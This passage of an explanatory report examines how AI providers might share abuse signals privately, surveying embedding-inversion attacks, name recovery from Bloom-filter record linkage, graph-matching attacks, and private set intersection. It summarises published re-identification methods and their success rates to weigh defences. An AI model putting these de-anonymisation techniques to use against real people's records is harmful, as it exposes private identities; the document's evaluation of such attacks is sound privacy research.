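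*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the same approach on newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral. It used 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of the scam operator's prompts. The attacker has the stolen embeddings and can send their own texts to the embedding model, as any paying customer can, but does not know its internal workings.

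| Embedding model | Numbers per text | General instructions recovered exactly | Health-related instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 1,024 | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 768 | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five professional graphics cards, which a company or criminal group could easily afford. The health-related instructions may have been easier because many follow set patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...", although Elaasar and Lopes did not test this explanation. Formulaic scam prompts might be similarly easy.

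These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but the two studies used different texts and settings, so the newer models aren't necessarily safer. Exact recovery is also a demanding standard, since a reconstruction with one wrong word can reveal nearly as much. Elaasar and Lopes report that the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were close in meaning to the originals, but the measure they used often gives high scores even to unrelated English sentences.

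They did not measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details survived, which is what matters most when a prompt contains a victim's messages. Morris and colleagues had already recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

One defence is to add a little random noise to the embedding before sharing it. The right amount barely affects matching but badly disrupts vec2text, because the attack then compares two noisy embeddings and responds to differences caused by the noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* by training another network to remove much of the noise first. Their attacker never sees a clean embedding, but does need access to the noisy embedding service and an estimate of the amount of noise, which they can get by submitting the same text several times.

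The results below use the F1 score, which is 1 if the attack recovers exactly the right words, in any order, and 0 if it recovers none. Wang and colleagues cut the recovered texts off at 32 tokens.

| Kind of text | No noise | Noise, ordinary attack | Noise, attack that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Python code | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
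| News articles | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Noise gave the toxic prompts almost no protection against the improved attack, and of the texts tested, these are the closest to what AI providers would want to share. News articles were better protected, at least partly because they averaged 61 tokens, about twice the length of the other texts. Length therefore offers some protection, but an attacker can still learn the subject of a long prompt. In a separate test, doubling the noise lowered the F1 score only from 0.77 to 0.72.

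Noise fails because it moves an embedding in a random direction, while the embeddings of real sentences occupy only a small part of the available space. A network that has learned roughly where that part lies can move the embedding back towards it. *TextCrafter* (2025) proposes calculating the noise for each embedding, instead of choosing it at random, to disrupt recovery as much as possible while keeping the embedding useful. Wang and colleagues tested only random noise, so their attack might not work as well against this defence. But a consortium needs the embeddings of two paraphrases to stay close enough to match, which limits how far any defence can move them.

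A consortium member would be well placed to carry out these attacks. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews the published methods and finds that each needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. One of the newest needs only the ability to query the model, without training or leaked texts. Keeping the model private could therefore hinder an outside thief, but every member has to use the model to encode its own prompts.

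### What companies have disclosed

It is unclear whether any AI provider shares hashes or embeddings of prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, but the Forum has not published the format they used. Companies have also shared some prompts through Lantern as plain text.

The closest published precedent comes from GIFCT, the consortium against terrorist material. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, March 2023) reported that GIFCT had begun using TLSH on the text inside PDFs, such as attackers' manifestos. GIFCT's database then held about 200 distinct texts, compared with 280,000 images and 90,000 videos. GIFCT still lists PDFs among the material it hashes.

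TLSH is much better suited to manifestos than to prompts. Manifestos are long, and supporters usually want to spread the original words, so copies tend to stay nearly the same. Many are already public, so a hash that reveals part of the text does less harm than it would for a private prompt.

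## Bloom-filter encodings for linking user records

Unlike cryptographic hashes, Bloom filters let two companies find out that Jon Doe and John Doe are probably the same person without showing each other the names. Health researchers and government agencies have used Bloom filters on databases of up to 114 million people. But researchers have found several ways to recover names from the filters, and have broken most of the encodings designed to be safer.

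*Privacy-preserving record linkage* (PPRL) means finding records of the same person in different databases by comparing encoded details instead of plain ones. Much of the work on it comes from medical research, where a hospital and a death registry may both have records of a patient but no shared identification number. They have to compare quasi-identifiers such as names, addresses and birth dates, which often contain mistakes.

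### From a name to a similarity score

Providers A and B first agree on which details to compare, how to format them, and which secret key to use. Each then splits the details into *bigrams*, which are overlapping two-letter pieces.

| Name | Bigrams | Number |
|---|---|---|
| JonDoe | Jo, on, nD, Do, oe | 5 |
| JohnDoe | Jo, oh, hn, nD, Do, oe | 6 |

The names share the four bigrams Jo, nD, Do and oe. The *Dice score* is twice the number of shared bigrams divided by the total number of bigrams in the two names. It ranges from 0 for names that share no bigrams to 1 for names with the same bigrams. Here it is (2 × 4) / (5 + 6) = 8/11, or about 0.73.

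To hide the bigrams, each provider records them in a Bloom filter, a string of bits that all start at 0. Suppose the filter has 1,024 bits and the providers use 10 hash functions that depend on their secret key. Each function maps a bigram to a position in the filter, and the provider sets the bit at that position to 1. Both providers get the same ten positions for "Jo", so similar names produce similar filters. On average, JonDoe sets about 49 bits and JohnDoe about 58, with about 39 set in both filters. The Dice score, calculated from bits instead of bigrams, is about 0.74.

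This is slightly higher than 0.73 because different bigrams sometimes land on the same position. Such collisions matter more in longer records. With n bigrams, k hash functions and a filter of ℓ bits, the expected number of bits set to 1 is

ℓ × (1 − (1 − 1/ℓ)<sup>nk</sup>)

A record with 30 bigrams therefore sets about 260 of the 1,024 bits. Two such records with no bigrams in common would still share about 66 bits by chance, giving them a score of about 0.25.

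The providers also need a threshold for declaring a match. *Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) required a Dice score above 0.85 in its linkage tests, which the two names alone would not reach. If the accounts also had the same birth date and address, adding 25 identical bigrams to each, the score would rise to 58/61, or about 0.95. The accounts would then match, but this depends on the scam operator giving both providers the same details.

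A separate organisation, the *linkage unit*, makes the comparison. Each provider sends it the filters, labelled with random record numbers, and keeps the key from it. The linkage unit reports which record numbers belong together. In medical research, it never receives the diagnoses, and the researchers who analyse the diagnoses never receive the names. In a consortium, the providers would learn which of their accounts matched and, ideally, nothing else. (Cryptographic protocols can give stronger guarantees, but their cost has kept most real projects on simpler encodings.)

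Armknecht and Schäfer list several large projects that have used Bloom filters. One in Brazil linked official records of around 114 million citizens. The LUMOS project in Australia linked the health records of more than a million patients from over 100 healthcare organisations. The method is popular partly because it is accurate. *Cryptanalysis of Basic Bloom Filters Used for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (Niedermeyer, Steinmetzer and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of more than 26 million healthcare records in which Bloom filters linked people as accurately as unencoded personal details did.

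### What a filter gives away

Without the key, the linkage unit can't run an ordinary dictionary attack. But filters must preserve similarity to be useful, and this also preserves patterns that an attacker can recognise. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025) lists the frequency, length and similarity of values among the weaknesses that attackers have exploited.

An attacker can identify common names by how often their filters appear, as with keyed hashes. When Niedermeyer and colleagues encoded 10,000 German surnames, the three most common filters appeared 67, 50 and 30 times, and the first probably stood for Müller, the most common German surname. Common bigrams cause a similar problem, because each sets the same bits in the filter of every name that contains it.

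Longer names and addresses set more bits to 1. With the settings above, five bigrams set about 49 bits and 30 set about 260, so a person with an exceptionally long name and address may stand out even if nobody else has the same ones.

Similarity between filters is harder to hide because the linkage unit has to measure it. If a filter closely resembles a dozen others, some of which also resemble one another, an attacker can search an ordinary list of people for someone whose details show the same pattern of similarities.

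### Recovering common names

A team led by Mehmet Kuzu published the first attack on these encodings in 2011. The team gave its attacker the complete list of voters from which it had drawn the encoded names, which made the task easier than usual. A second study tested the attack on data from real hospital patients, and it did much worse. With 42 candidate names, the program had found no solution after almost a week. With 20, it correctly identified four within seconds.

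Niedermeyer and colleagues recovered surnames from the encoded records without the key, using only a public list of common surnames and knowledge of how the encoding worked. They exploited a shortcut in the original method, which calculated all 15 positions for a bigram from two hash functions and so spaced them at regular intervals. That left a million possible patterns, of which only 3,952 fitted the filters that appeared more than once. The attack recovered all 934 surnames behind those filters, which accounted for about a third of the records.

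Choosing the positions independently removes this regularity. Another proposed improvement was to put several details, such as first name, surname and birthplace, into one filter so that fewer people would have identical filters. In *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records*, Kroll and Steinmetzer (2014) showed that this was not enough by automating the attack and adapting it to these combined filters.

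Later attacks work even without the shortcut. In 2019, a team led by Anushka Vidanage published one that searches for groups of bits that are often all 1 together, since a common bigram sets the same bits in many filters. It works even if every filter in the database is different, and the attacker doesn't need to know the number of hash functions. Peter Christen's team published another the same year that matches the most common filters with the most common names. If a name contains "er" and its filter has a 0 at some position, then "er" can't hash to that position. Ruling out positions across many names gradually reveals which positions each bigram does hash to.

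Most of the results below come from the review of earlier attacks in *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Vidanage, Christen and colleagues, 2020). Niedermeyer and colleagues describe Kuzu's attack.

| Attack | Encoded data | What the attacker had | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzu's team, 2011 | First names of 20,000 US voters | The full voter list and the number of hash functions | The 400 most common of about 3,500 names |
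| Niedermeyer and colleagues, 2014 | 10,000 German surnames | A list of common surnames and the hashing method | The 934 most common surnames |
| Kroll and Steinmetzer, 2014 | 100,000 filters with several details each | Lists of common names and other values | 44% of the values |
| Mitchell's team, 2017 | Nearly 470,000 US voter records | Every setting, including the secret keys | 77% of the values |
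| Vidanage's team, 2019 | About 220,000 US voter records | Knowledge of which bigrams are common | About 35,000 values, some only partly |
| Christen's team, 2019 | A large database of names | A plain database with similar names | The most common first names and surnames |

These percentages can't be ranked directly, because the attackers knew different things and the studies counted success differently. For example, the 35,000 figure for the 2019 attack by Vidanage's team includes partial recoveries. *Strengthening Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage using Diffusion* (Armknecht, Heng and Schnell, 2023) cites a stricter count of at most 27,665 correct records out of 222,251, or about 12%.

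The attack by Mitchell's team is relevant to a consortium because every member would have the keys, as the attacker did. A member could test guesses against another member's filters just as it could with keyed hashes. The other attacks assume that the linkage unit follows the rules and doesn't work with any of the database owners. If it secretly cooperated with one member, that member's key would expose everyone else's records.

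### Matching networks of similar records

In 2020, Vidanage and colleagues presented an attack that works on any encoding from which the linkage unit can calculate how similar two records are. The attacker draws a network in which each encoded record is a point and lines connect similar records. They draw another from an unencoded list of people, then look for points in the two networks with similar surroundings. John Smith's record, for instance, might resemble those of many other Smiths and several other Johns, while the record of someone with a rare surname might resemble almost no others.

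Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague had already used this idea against a method from Britain's Office for National Statistics. The Office had avoided Bloom filters because nobody had fully examined their security, and it proposed keyed hashes with tables of similar names instead. The researchers turned those tables into a network and re-identified up to 93% of more than 390,000 records.

Vidanage and colleagues tested Bloom filters and two newer encodings meant to be safer: tabulation MinHash, which adapts the MinHash method for texts, and two-step hashing, which turns each record into a set of numbers. Their attacker had an unencoded database and knew which details the filters contained. In some tests the attacker also estimated the encoding's settings and used them to predict how the encoding would change each similarity score.

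The table shows the share of 25,343 simulated European census records that the attack re-identified correctly, averaged over various settings.

| Details encoded | Encoding | Without adjusted scores | With adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name and surname | Bloom filter | 21.5% | 39.8% |
| First name and surname | Tabulation MinHash | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| First name and surname | Two-step hashing | 27.2% | 58.8% |
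| Names and street address | Bloom filter | 10.0% | 67.3% |
| Names and street address | Tabulation MinHash | 32.9% | 33.4% |
| Names and street address | Two-step hashing | 0.4% | 22.5% |

In Vidanage and colleagues' results for Bloom filters, adding the street raised the attack's success rate from 39.8% to 67.3% when the attacker adjusted the scores. This contradicts their conclusion that encoding more details makes the attack less accurate. An attacker who knows the settings can apparently exploit the extra information.

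The test also made the attack easier because the plain database contained exactly the same people as the encoded one. The attacker knew who was in the encoded database and only had to work out which code belonged to whom. In practice, somebody trying to identify a hospital's patients might have a phone book that includes many people who never went there and omits some who did.

Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, tested how the overlap between two databases affects the attack. They defined overlap as twice the number of people in both databases, divided by the total number of records. They encoded 4,000 records, then lowered the overlap by adding other people to the attacker's list. The attack identified everyone at 100% overlap but nobody below 90%.

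The attack worked at slightly lower overlaps when the 4,000 people came from one neighbourhood, with some success at 88%. Heng and colleagues suspect that relatives who share a surname and an address give the network a more distinctive shape. However, the attack failed completely when the attacker had a list of 10,000 people, even though the list included all 5,000 people in the encoded database. By their definition, this is an overlap of 67%.

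They therefore suggest adding fake records to the encoded database. In their test, adding 25% more records reduced the attack's success from 100% to zero. They say this lowered the overlap to 80%, but their own definition gives about 89%, which is much closer to the point where the attack starts to work. Providers would also need to prevent the fake records from matching real customers.

These failures are stronger evidence about this particular attack than about Bloom filters in general, since a better attack might need less overlap. In the 2022 paper, Armknecht and co-authors argued that the attack should not stop people from using the technique. Schäfer, Armknecht and Heng returned to the subject in *R+R* (2024), and in 2026 Armknecht and Schäfer wrote that encodings vulnerable to graph matching "should no longer be considered secure".

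Other encodings have not clearly solved the problem. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) compared four encodings under the 2020 attack and found that Bloom filters gave the least privacy and two-step hashing the most. The attacker in this comparison also had the same data and settings as the people who encoded the records. Another method hashes combinations of details, such as a surname with a birth date, and compares the hashes. *A Privacy Attack on Multiple Dynamic Match-key based Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* describes an attack on this method, and Armknecht and Schäfer say researchers broke it within a year of its publication.

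### The last scheme that seemed to resist

Armknecht and colleagues tried to stop these attacks in 2023 by adding *diffusion*, a standard technique in encryption. Each bit of the final code depends on several secretly chosen bits of the Bloom filter, and is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Nearly identical records still get similar codes, but the codes of moderately similar records look almost unrelated, so the attacker has little of the network to match.

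Combining filter bits worked well against the older attack, ordinary graph matching. With the recommended settings of 10 hash functions and 10 filter bits in each combination, that attack identified only 2 of 1,000 records in a later test. But Armknecht and Schäfer then designed an attack that identified 905 of the same 1,000. With other settings, their attack identified up to 91.6% of records, and it took less than an hour.

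The new attack compares groups of records instead of pairs. For example, in a group of four people called Anna Smith, Anna Jones, Mark Smith and Mark Jones, each first name and surname occurs twice. If an attacker keeps only the bigrams that occur an odd number of times across the four names, hardly any remain. Applying the same rule to the 1s in the four codes also leaves mostly zeros, because the underlying filters are mostly zeros and their bits rarely collide. The attacker can therefore find groups that cancel out in both databases and use them to connect the two networks.

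The success rate depends heavily on the data. Armknecht and Schäfer created their 1,000 records from only 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities, because the usual test databases contained too few groups that cancelled out. The attacker also needed an unencoded database with many of the same people. A real database with birth dates and street addresses would probably contain far fewer suitable groups, but accounts that a program creates from a short list of names could closely resemble the test records.

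The attack also stopped working when the encoding used 20 hash functions. More hash functions fill more of the filter, so more bigrams collide and the groups no longer cancel out neatly. Diffusion with these settings may still be usable, although the fuller filters made linking less accurate. The claim that the attack broke the last secure scheme is therefore fair for the settings the scheme's designers had recommended, but not for every setting.

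### SAUL and what it still leaks

Armknecht and Schäfer propose a replacement called SAUL, the Scheme for Anonymous Utility-preserving Linkage. It assigns several random bit strings to every possible bigram, four in the recommended version. To encode a record, a provider takes the first string for each bigram in the record and keeps the most common bit at each position. It repeats this with the second, third and fourth strings, then combines the four results with the odd-or-even rule.

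About half the bits in a SAUL code are 1 whether the record is short or long, so the code reveals very little about the record's length. The majority vote also prevents groups of codes from cancelling out. In tests of the recommended version on the same 1,000 records, neither the new attack nor ordinary graph matching did better than random guessing.

SAUL still reveals how similar two records are when they are fairly close. For records with the same number of bigrams and a Dice score of s, the probability that two codes agree at any position is approximately

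1/2 + 1/2 × (2/π × arcsin s)<sup>4</sup>

| Dice score of the records | Share of bits that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% |
| 0.73 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 70% |
| 1 | 100% |

Armknecht and Schäfer consider this leak tolerable because fewer than 0.5% of record pairs in typical databases have a score of 0.5 or more. That is reassuring for most people, but the exceptions would include relatives at one address and multiple accounts opened by one person, which are the accounts a consortium wants to find.

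Armknecht and Schäfer also propose a formal security test. An attacker chooses two databases that have the same pattern of matches and the same similarity scores among matching records, receives an encoding of one, and has to identify which database was encoded. The attack on diffusion succeeded every time, but the same attack did no better than chance against SAUL. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove SAUL is secure, and that they don't see how to derive its security from any established mathematical assumption.

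Bloom-filter encoding reduces matching accuracy only slightly. Researchers matched 24,613 simulated customer records, many with errors, to a reference list. The F1 score below is 100% when there are no false or missed matches.

| Encoding | F1 score | Time to encode 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | 99.0% | Less than half the time for diffusion |
| Bloom filter with diffusion | 96.4% | 12.6 seconds |
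| SAUL | 97.7% | 13.9 seconds |

SAUL is therefore practical, and on current evidence it is the most promising of these encodings. But that evidence comes from its designers, who tested it mainly against attacks they already knew, and diffusion looked equally promising in 2023.

### Hardening the filters

Many organisations already have systems built around Bloom filters and would rather strengthen them than replace them. Methods for *hardening* a filter include combining each bit with its neighbours and adding random noise. Armknecht and colleagues found that every method proposed before theirs made linking slower or less accurate, and that none had a proper security analysis.

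Salting has the best evidence behind it. Here it means adding a stable detail, such as the year of birth, to the hashing of every bigram. A Müller born in 1980 then has a different filter from one born in 1981, which hides how common the surname is. According to *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, the German Research Foundation's summary of work it funded, salting can significantly reduce the success of attacks. The same project found that the method German cancer registries use is more vulnerable to almost trivial attacks than earlier publications had suggested.

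Salting works only if both databases have the same value for the detail used as the salt. Hospitals usually know when their patients were born, but a scammer can give each provider a different birth year, and the two filters will then look unrelated even if every other detail is the same.

### Why differential privacy fits badly

Some researchers have tried to give Bloom filters a mathematical privacy guarantee through *differential privacy*, which adds calibrated random noise to data. Under the usual definition, if two databases differ by one person's record, the probability of any result may differ between them by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε measures the loss of privacy. When ε is small, the results reveal almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the database.

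Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The use of differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage* that differential privacy is the wrong tool for record linkage. It suits statistics about a population, where blurring one person's contribution does little harm. Record linkage has to find a specific person, and noise that hides that person from everyone also hides them from the linkage unit.

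The most common approach flips each bit of the filter with some probability f. If a bigram sets k bits, the privacy loss is

ε = k × ln((1 − f) / f)

With 20 hash functions and 10% of bits flipped, ε is about 44. Experts recommend a value of 1 or less, and Ziyad and colleagues report an average of 4.39 in real applications. Because ε is in the exponent, a value of 44 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10<sup>19</sup>, which is no meaningful limit. To bring ε down to 1, the providers would have to flip nearly 49% of the bits, and at 50% the filter would contain only noise.

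Even a low ε would protect individual bigrams, not the person's identity. Bit flipping came from work on user profiles, where each item in the filter was one of a person's interests and the aim was to hide each interest. Hiding whether a name contains "oh" doesn't hide John Doe, since the rest of his filter can still identify him.

Ziyad and colleagues tested this on North Carolina voter records by trying to recover the 20 most common values from filters that encoded different details. The table shows how many values they identified exactly, then how many they narrowed to several guesses that included the right one.

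| Details encoded | No bits flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 20, 0 | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Surname | 20, 0 | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Both names | 1, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Names and street address | 9, 7 | 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Names, street address and postcode | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Adding noise by flipping bits made no difference when the filter encoded a single name, and it seems to have helped the attacker when the filter encoded both names. It gave some protection only when the filter also included the street. Once the postcode was in the filter too, the attack failed even without noise, so combining several details in one filter protected people better than the noise did. But this was a basic attack aimed at the most common values, and Kroll and Steinmetzer had already recovered many values from filters that encoded several details.

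To measure accuracy, Ziyad and colleagues searched for 1,000 voter records in a set of about a million that contained an exact copy of each. On average, more than 84% of the 1,000 records were still matched correctly after 20% of the bits in the encodings were flipped, but none were after 50% were flipped. Accuracy would presumably be lower for records with spelling mistakes.

The providers also have to choose which bits to flip. If each chooses at random, even identical records get different codes. If they flip the same positions in every record, they add almost no protection, because the patterns stay the same throughout the database. A linkage unit sorts similar records into groups before comparing them, and other researchers add fake records to these groups. This hides the size of each group, but the linkage unit still receives the same codes for the real people.

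Ziyad and colleagues recommend choosing an encoding without the known weaknesses instead of repairing a weak one. They point to their own earlier method, which compares each record with sets of reference values. They say it deals with every known weakness except the similarity between records, which also remains in SAUL.

### How accounts at AI providers differ

None of these tests used accounts from AI providers. Most used voter lists, simulated census records or invented names, and the real deployments mainly involve patients and citizens. In such data, two records of the same person usually differ by accident. Armknecht and Schäfer imitated these differences by cutting words short, leaving out details and swapping letters. A banned user, however, has a reason to change everything. If Jon Doe returns as Peter Hall, the two names share no bigrams, so no encoding of the names can show that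 they are similar.

A hospital normally has a patient's legal name, birth date and home address, but an AI account may have little more than an email address, a phone number and payment details. Bigrams don't suit these details well, because a small difference in a phone number or email address often means a different person, while in a name it is often a typing error. The phone numbers 12025550143 and 12025550144 have a Dice score of 0.89, above the threshold of 0.85, though they probably belong to strangers. The addresses jondoe@gmail.com and msmith@gmail.com score 0.60 because they have the same ending.

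AI providers also have users worldwide. A three-character Chinese name has only two bigrams, and the same person may write it in Latin letters at another provider. Settings that worked for German surnames or American voters might therefore produce many more errors with such names.

One person may have many accounts, as the fake-news producer in Bangladesh did, and hundreds of employees may share a business account. Record linkage usually assumes that each person has one record in each database. In Armknecht and Schäfer's tests, for example, two records matched only if each was the other's closest counterpart, a rule that would miss most of a scammer's accounts.

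Researchers who link a hospital's records to a registry expect many patients to appear in both. A consortium would instead compare millions of ordinary accounts with a much shorter list of banned ones, so even a low error rate could produce more false matches than true ones.

A short list of banned accounts would be fairly hard to attack by itself. Ziyad and colleagues considered their samples of 1,000 records too small for a meaningful frequency attack. Graph matching would also work poorly if the attacker had only a huge general list. Ten million customers in a collection of 5.7 billion leaked addresses would give an overlap of about 0.35%, far below the 90% at which the attack failed on random records.

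But to find returning abusers, the linkage unit needs filters for the accounts the providers want to check as well as for the banned accounts, and the accounts to check could include most of the providers' customers. The unit would then have millions of records to search for common names and familiar patterns, and nearly all of those records would be about people whom nobody suspects of anything.

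## Private set intersection and other cryptographic matching

Bloom filters leak because the linkage unit can study every record it receives. *Private set intersection* (PSI) is a cryptographic protocol that lets two providers learn which items their lists share and little else. Neither provider receives codes that it could test guesses against in private. PSI is now fast enough to find exact matches between lists of millions of items, but matching that tolerates small differences is much slower. No protocol can stop a provider from entering the details of someone it is merely curious about.

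PSI is a form of *secure multi-party computation*, a family of methods that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data.

### A protocol with two short lists

One of the oldest forms of private set intersection uses double encryption. Each provider has a secret key, and encrypting a value with both keys gives the same result in either order. Suppose Provider A has banned two phone numbers and Provider B wants to know whether any of its three customers use them.

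Both providers first turn each phone number into an ordinary number with the same public hash. To encrypt it, they raise it to a secret power and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. Provider A's secret power is 3 and Provider B's is 5. (Real systems use enormous numbers or elliptic curves, so nobody can work out the key by trying every possibility.)

| Phone number | On whose list | After hashing | Encrypted by its owner | Encrypted by both |
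|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12025550143 | A | 2 | 8 | **16** |
| 12025550178 | A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 12025550143 | B | 2 | 9 | **16** |
| 12025550112 | B | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 12025550165 | B | 13 | 4 | 18 |

1. Provider B encrypts its list and sends 9, 12 and 4 to Provider A.
2. Provider A encrypts these again and returns 16, 3 and 18 in the same order. It also encrypts its own list once and sends 6 and 8, in random order.
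3. Provider B encrypts 6 and 8 with its own key, which gives 2 and 16, and looks for these among the values it got back.

The 16 appears in both sets because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as 5 and then 3. It came back in the first position, so Provider B knows that its first customer's number is on the banned list. Provider B also learns that the list has two entries, but not what the other one is. Provider A learns only that Provider B entered three items.

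Meta's *Private matching for compute* describes a variant in which each side shuffles the values before returning them. Provider B would then learn that one customer matched, but not which one.

### Guesses that still get through

Provider B now holds an encrypted copy of Provider A's banned list. To test a guessed phone number against it, Provider B would have to encrypt the guess with Provider A's key, which it doesn't have. This blocks the dictionary attacks that work on plain hashes, and on keyed hashes when every member has the key. Google's *Private Join and Compute* explains that the values stay hidden as long as one of the two keys remains secret. A thief who breaks into Provider B gets Provider B's own list and any matches, but can't uncover the rest of Provider A's list.

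Provider B can put guesses into its own list, and Provider A can't tell because it sees only encrypted values. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) acknowledges that every system of this kind has this weakness and that only a limit on queries can contain it.

Faster protocols also let a dishonest member test guesses more quickly. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports comparing two lists of 16.8 million items in 14.4 seconds on a laptop. At that rate, a dishonest Provider B could test all of the roughly 506 million American mobile numbers against Provider A's list in about seven minutes. Provider A could refuse, because it would see how many items Provider B entered, but a large provider could still hide a few thousand guesses among its own customers' numbers.

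A correct match also reveals to Provider B that this person had an account with Provider A and that Provider A banned it. If Provider A entered all its customers instead of only the banned ones, Provider B would learn which people use both services. Even the number of matches alone can expose someone if a provider compares the results for two lists that differ by one person.

Many protocols also assume that both sides follow the steps. In *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, Han, Kim and colleagues found a flaw in a security proof for one family of fast protocols, and practical attacks that a cheating party could use. Protection against cheating can add little running time, since Ling and colleagues' protocol took 0.76 seconds for a million items per side with it and 0.74 seconds without it. But this protection only makes the parties carry out the steps correctly, and can't check that a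 phone number belongs to a real customer or that a banned person did anything wrong.

### Apple's plan and the list nobody could check

Apple's 2021 plan to find known child abuse images in iCloud photos relied on private set intersection (PSI). Each device would hold an encrypted list of the known images' NeuralHash codes. When someone uploaded a photo, the device would compute the photo's code and attach an encrypted package containing a small copy of the photo. Apple could open the package's outer layer only if the code was on the list, and the device would not learn whether it was.

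The device locked the pictures' contents with a second key that Apple could recover only after about 30 matches, so a single match would not have let Apple see the picture. This technique, *threshold secret sharing*, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and 30 determine a curve described by a polynomial of degree 29. If the key is the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each matching photograph reveals one other point on the curve, then 30 matches are enough to calculate the key, but with 29, every possible key still fits. The threshold was meant to protect people from NeuralHash's occasional false matches.

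It did not answer the main objection, which was about the hash list. Hawkes and colleagues explain that Apple or NCMEC, its partner on the plan, could add any hashes to the list if a government pressed them or an attacker broke in. A government looking for dissidents could ask them to add hashes of protest images, and the 30-match rule would offer little protection to someone who had saved 30 of those images.

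Users couldn't check for such entries because the list was encrypted. Apple had a good reason to encrypt it, since a readable list would help people evade the system or force matches. Apple also promised to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions supplied, and to have staff review the matches. Both measures would have made abuse harder, but users would still have had to trust Apple to carry them out.

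Hawkes and colleagues also cite research showing that someone could hide a second function, such as face recognition, inside the matching software on a device. Apple abandoned the plan, and in August 2023 it said it could not have built the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

*Committed vector oblivious linear evaluation and its applications* (2025) presents a form of private set intersection in which a server has to use the same list with every client. The server could not secretly add an entry to the list it uses with one person's device, but it could still add that entry to the list it uses with everyone.

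AI providers would not need to put a list on anyone's device, because prompts and account details already reach their servers. But they still could not inspect one another's lists. If Provider A banned a journalist for criticising it and listed the account as fraudulent, Provider B would see the entry only if the journalist was also its customer. It would then have to ask Provider A for the evidence.

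### What matching costs

Ziyad and colleagues cite a 2018 secure-computation system that took over eight hours to link two sets of 10,000 records, with 21 computers for each database owner.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to exact matching. Ling and colleagues compared two lists of about a million items in 0.74 seconds on a fast local network, or 3.1 seconds over a 100-megabit connection. For a provider that may want to check one new account at a time, *Labeled Private Set Intersection From Distributed Point Function* (2025) reports checking one item against 16.8 million in 1.19 seconds. Each entry in that test carried a short label, which a consortium could use to record the reason for a ban.

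Exact matching is fast because identical items get identical encrypted values, which a computer can look up. "Jon Doe" and "John Doe" get different values, so a protocol that tolerates such differences, known as *fuzzy PSI*, usually has to compare every pair of items, which means a trillion pairs for two lists of a million items each.

Rausch and colleagues designed xDup for humanitarian organisations that want to find people registered for aid with more than one organisation. Each organisation turns a person's name, birth date and other details into a 511-bit code and splits it between two servers. For the code 1011, it might send the random string 0110 to one server and 1101 to the other. The second string has a 1 wherever the first differs from the code. Either string alone looks random, but comparing the two gives the code.

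The comparison relies on *oblivious transfer*, in which one party offers several messages and the other receives one without revealing which it chose. In the simplest version, two parties each hold a code. For every bit, the first party picks a random number and offers two messages, that number and that number plus 1, arranged so that the second party receives the larger one only if their bits differ. After the last bit, the sum of the messages the second party received exceeds the sum of the random numbers by the Hamming distance. Neither party knows both sums, and a final oblivious transfer reveals only whether the distance is within the threshold. xDup's servers do the same with their halves of the codes.

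Blass and Noubir, in *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption*, use a different method whose network traffic grows with the combined length of the lists instead of the number of pairs, but it needs far more computation. Rausch and colleagues matched 256 codes against 256 others in 1.12 seconds, while Blass and Noubir's protocol took 1,710 seconds at similar settings.

| Source | Kind of match | Lists compared | Time |
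|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 system cited by Ziyad and colleagues | Record linkage | 10,000 and 10,000 | Over 8 hours |
| Ling and colleagues | Exact | 1 million and 1 million | 0.74 seconds |
| *Labeled Private Set Intersection From Distributed Point Function* | Exact | 1 and 16.8 million | 1.19 seconds |
| Rausch and colleagues | Fuzzy, 256-bit codes | 1 and 1 million | 8.7 seconds |
| Rausch and colleagues | Fuzzy, 511-bit codes split between servers | 2,048 and 131,072 | About 3 hours (estimated) |
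| Blass and Noubir | Fuzzy, 16-bit codes | 128 and 131,000 | 90 minutes |

The three-hour estimate is for 268 million comparisons on one four-core cloud machine, whereas the 2018 system needed over eight hours and 42 computers for 100 million pairs. This is still slow for a large provider. Checking ten million accounts against the same 131,072 records would take that machine about 20 months, though using more machines would shorten the time.

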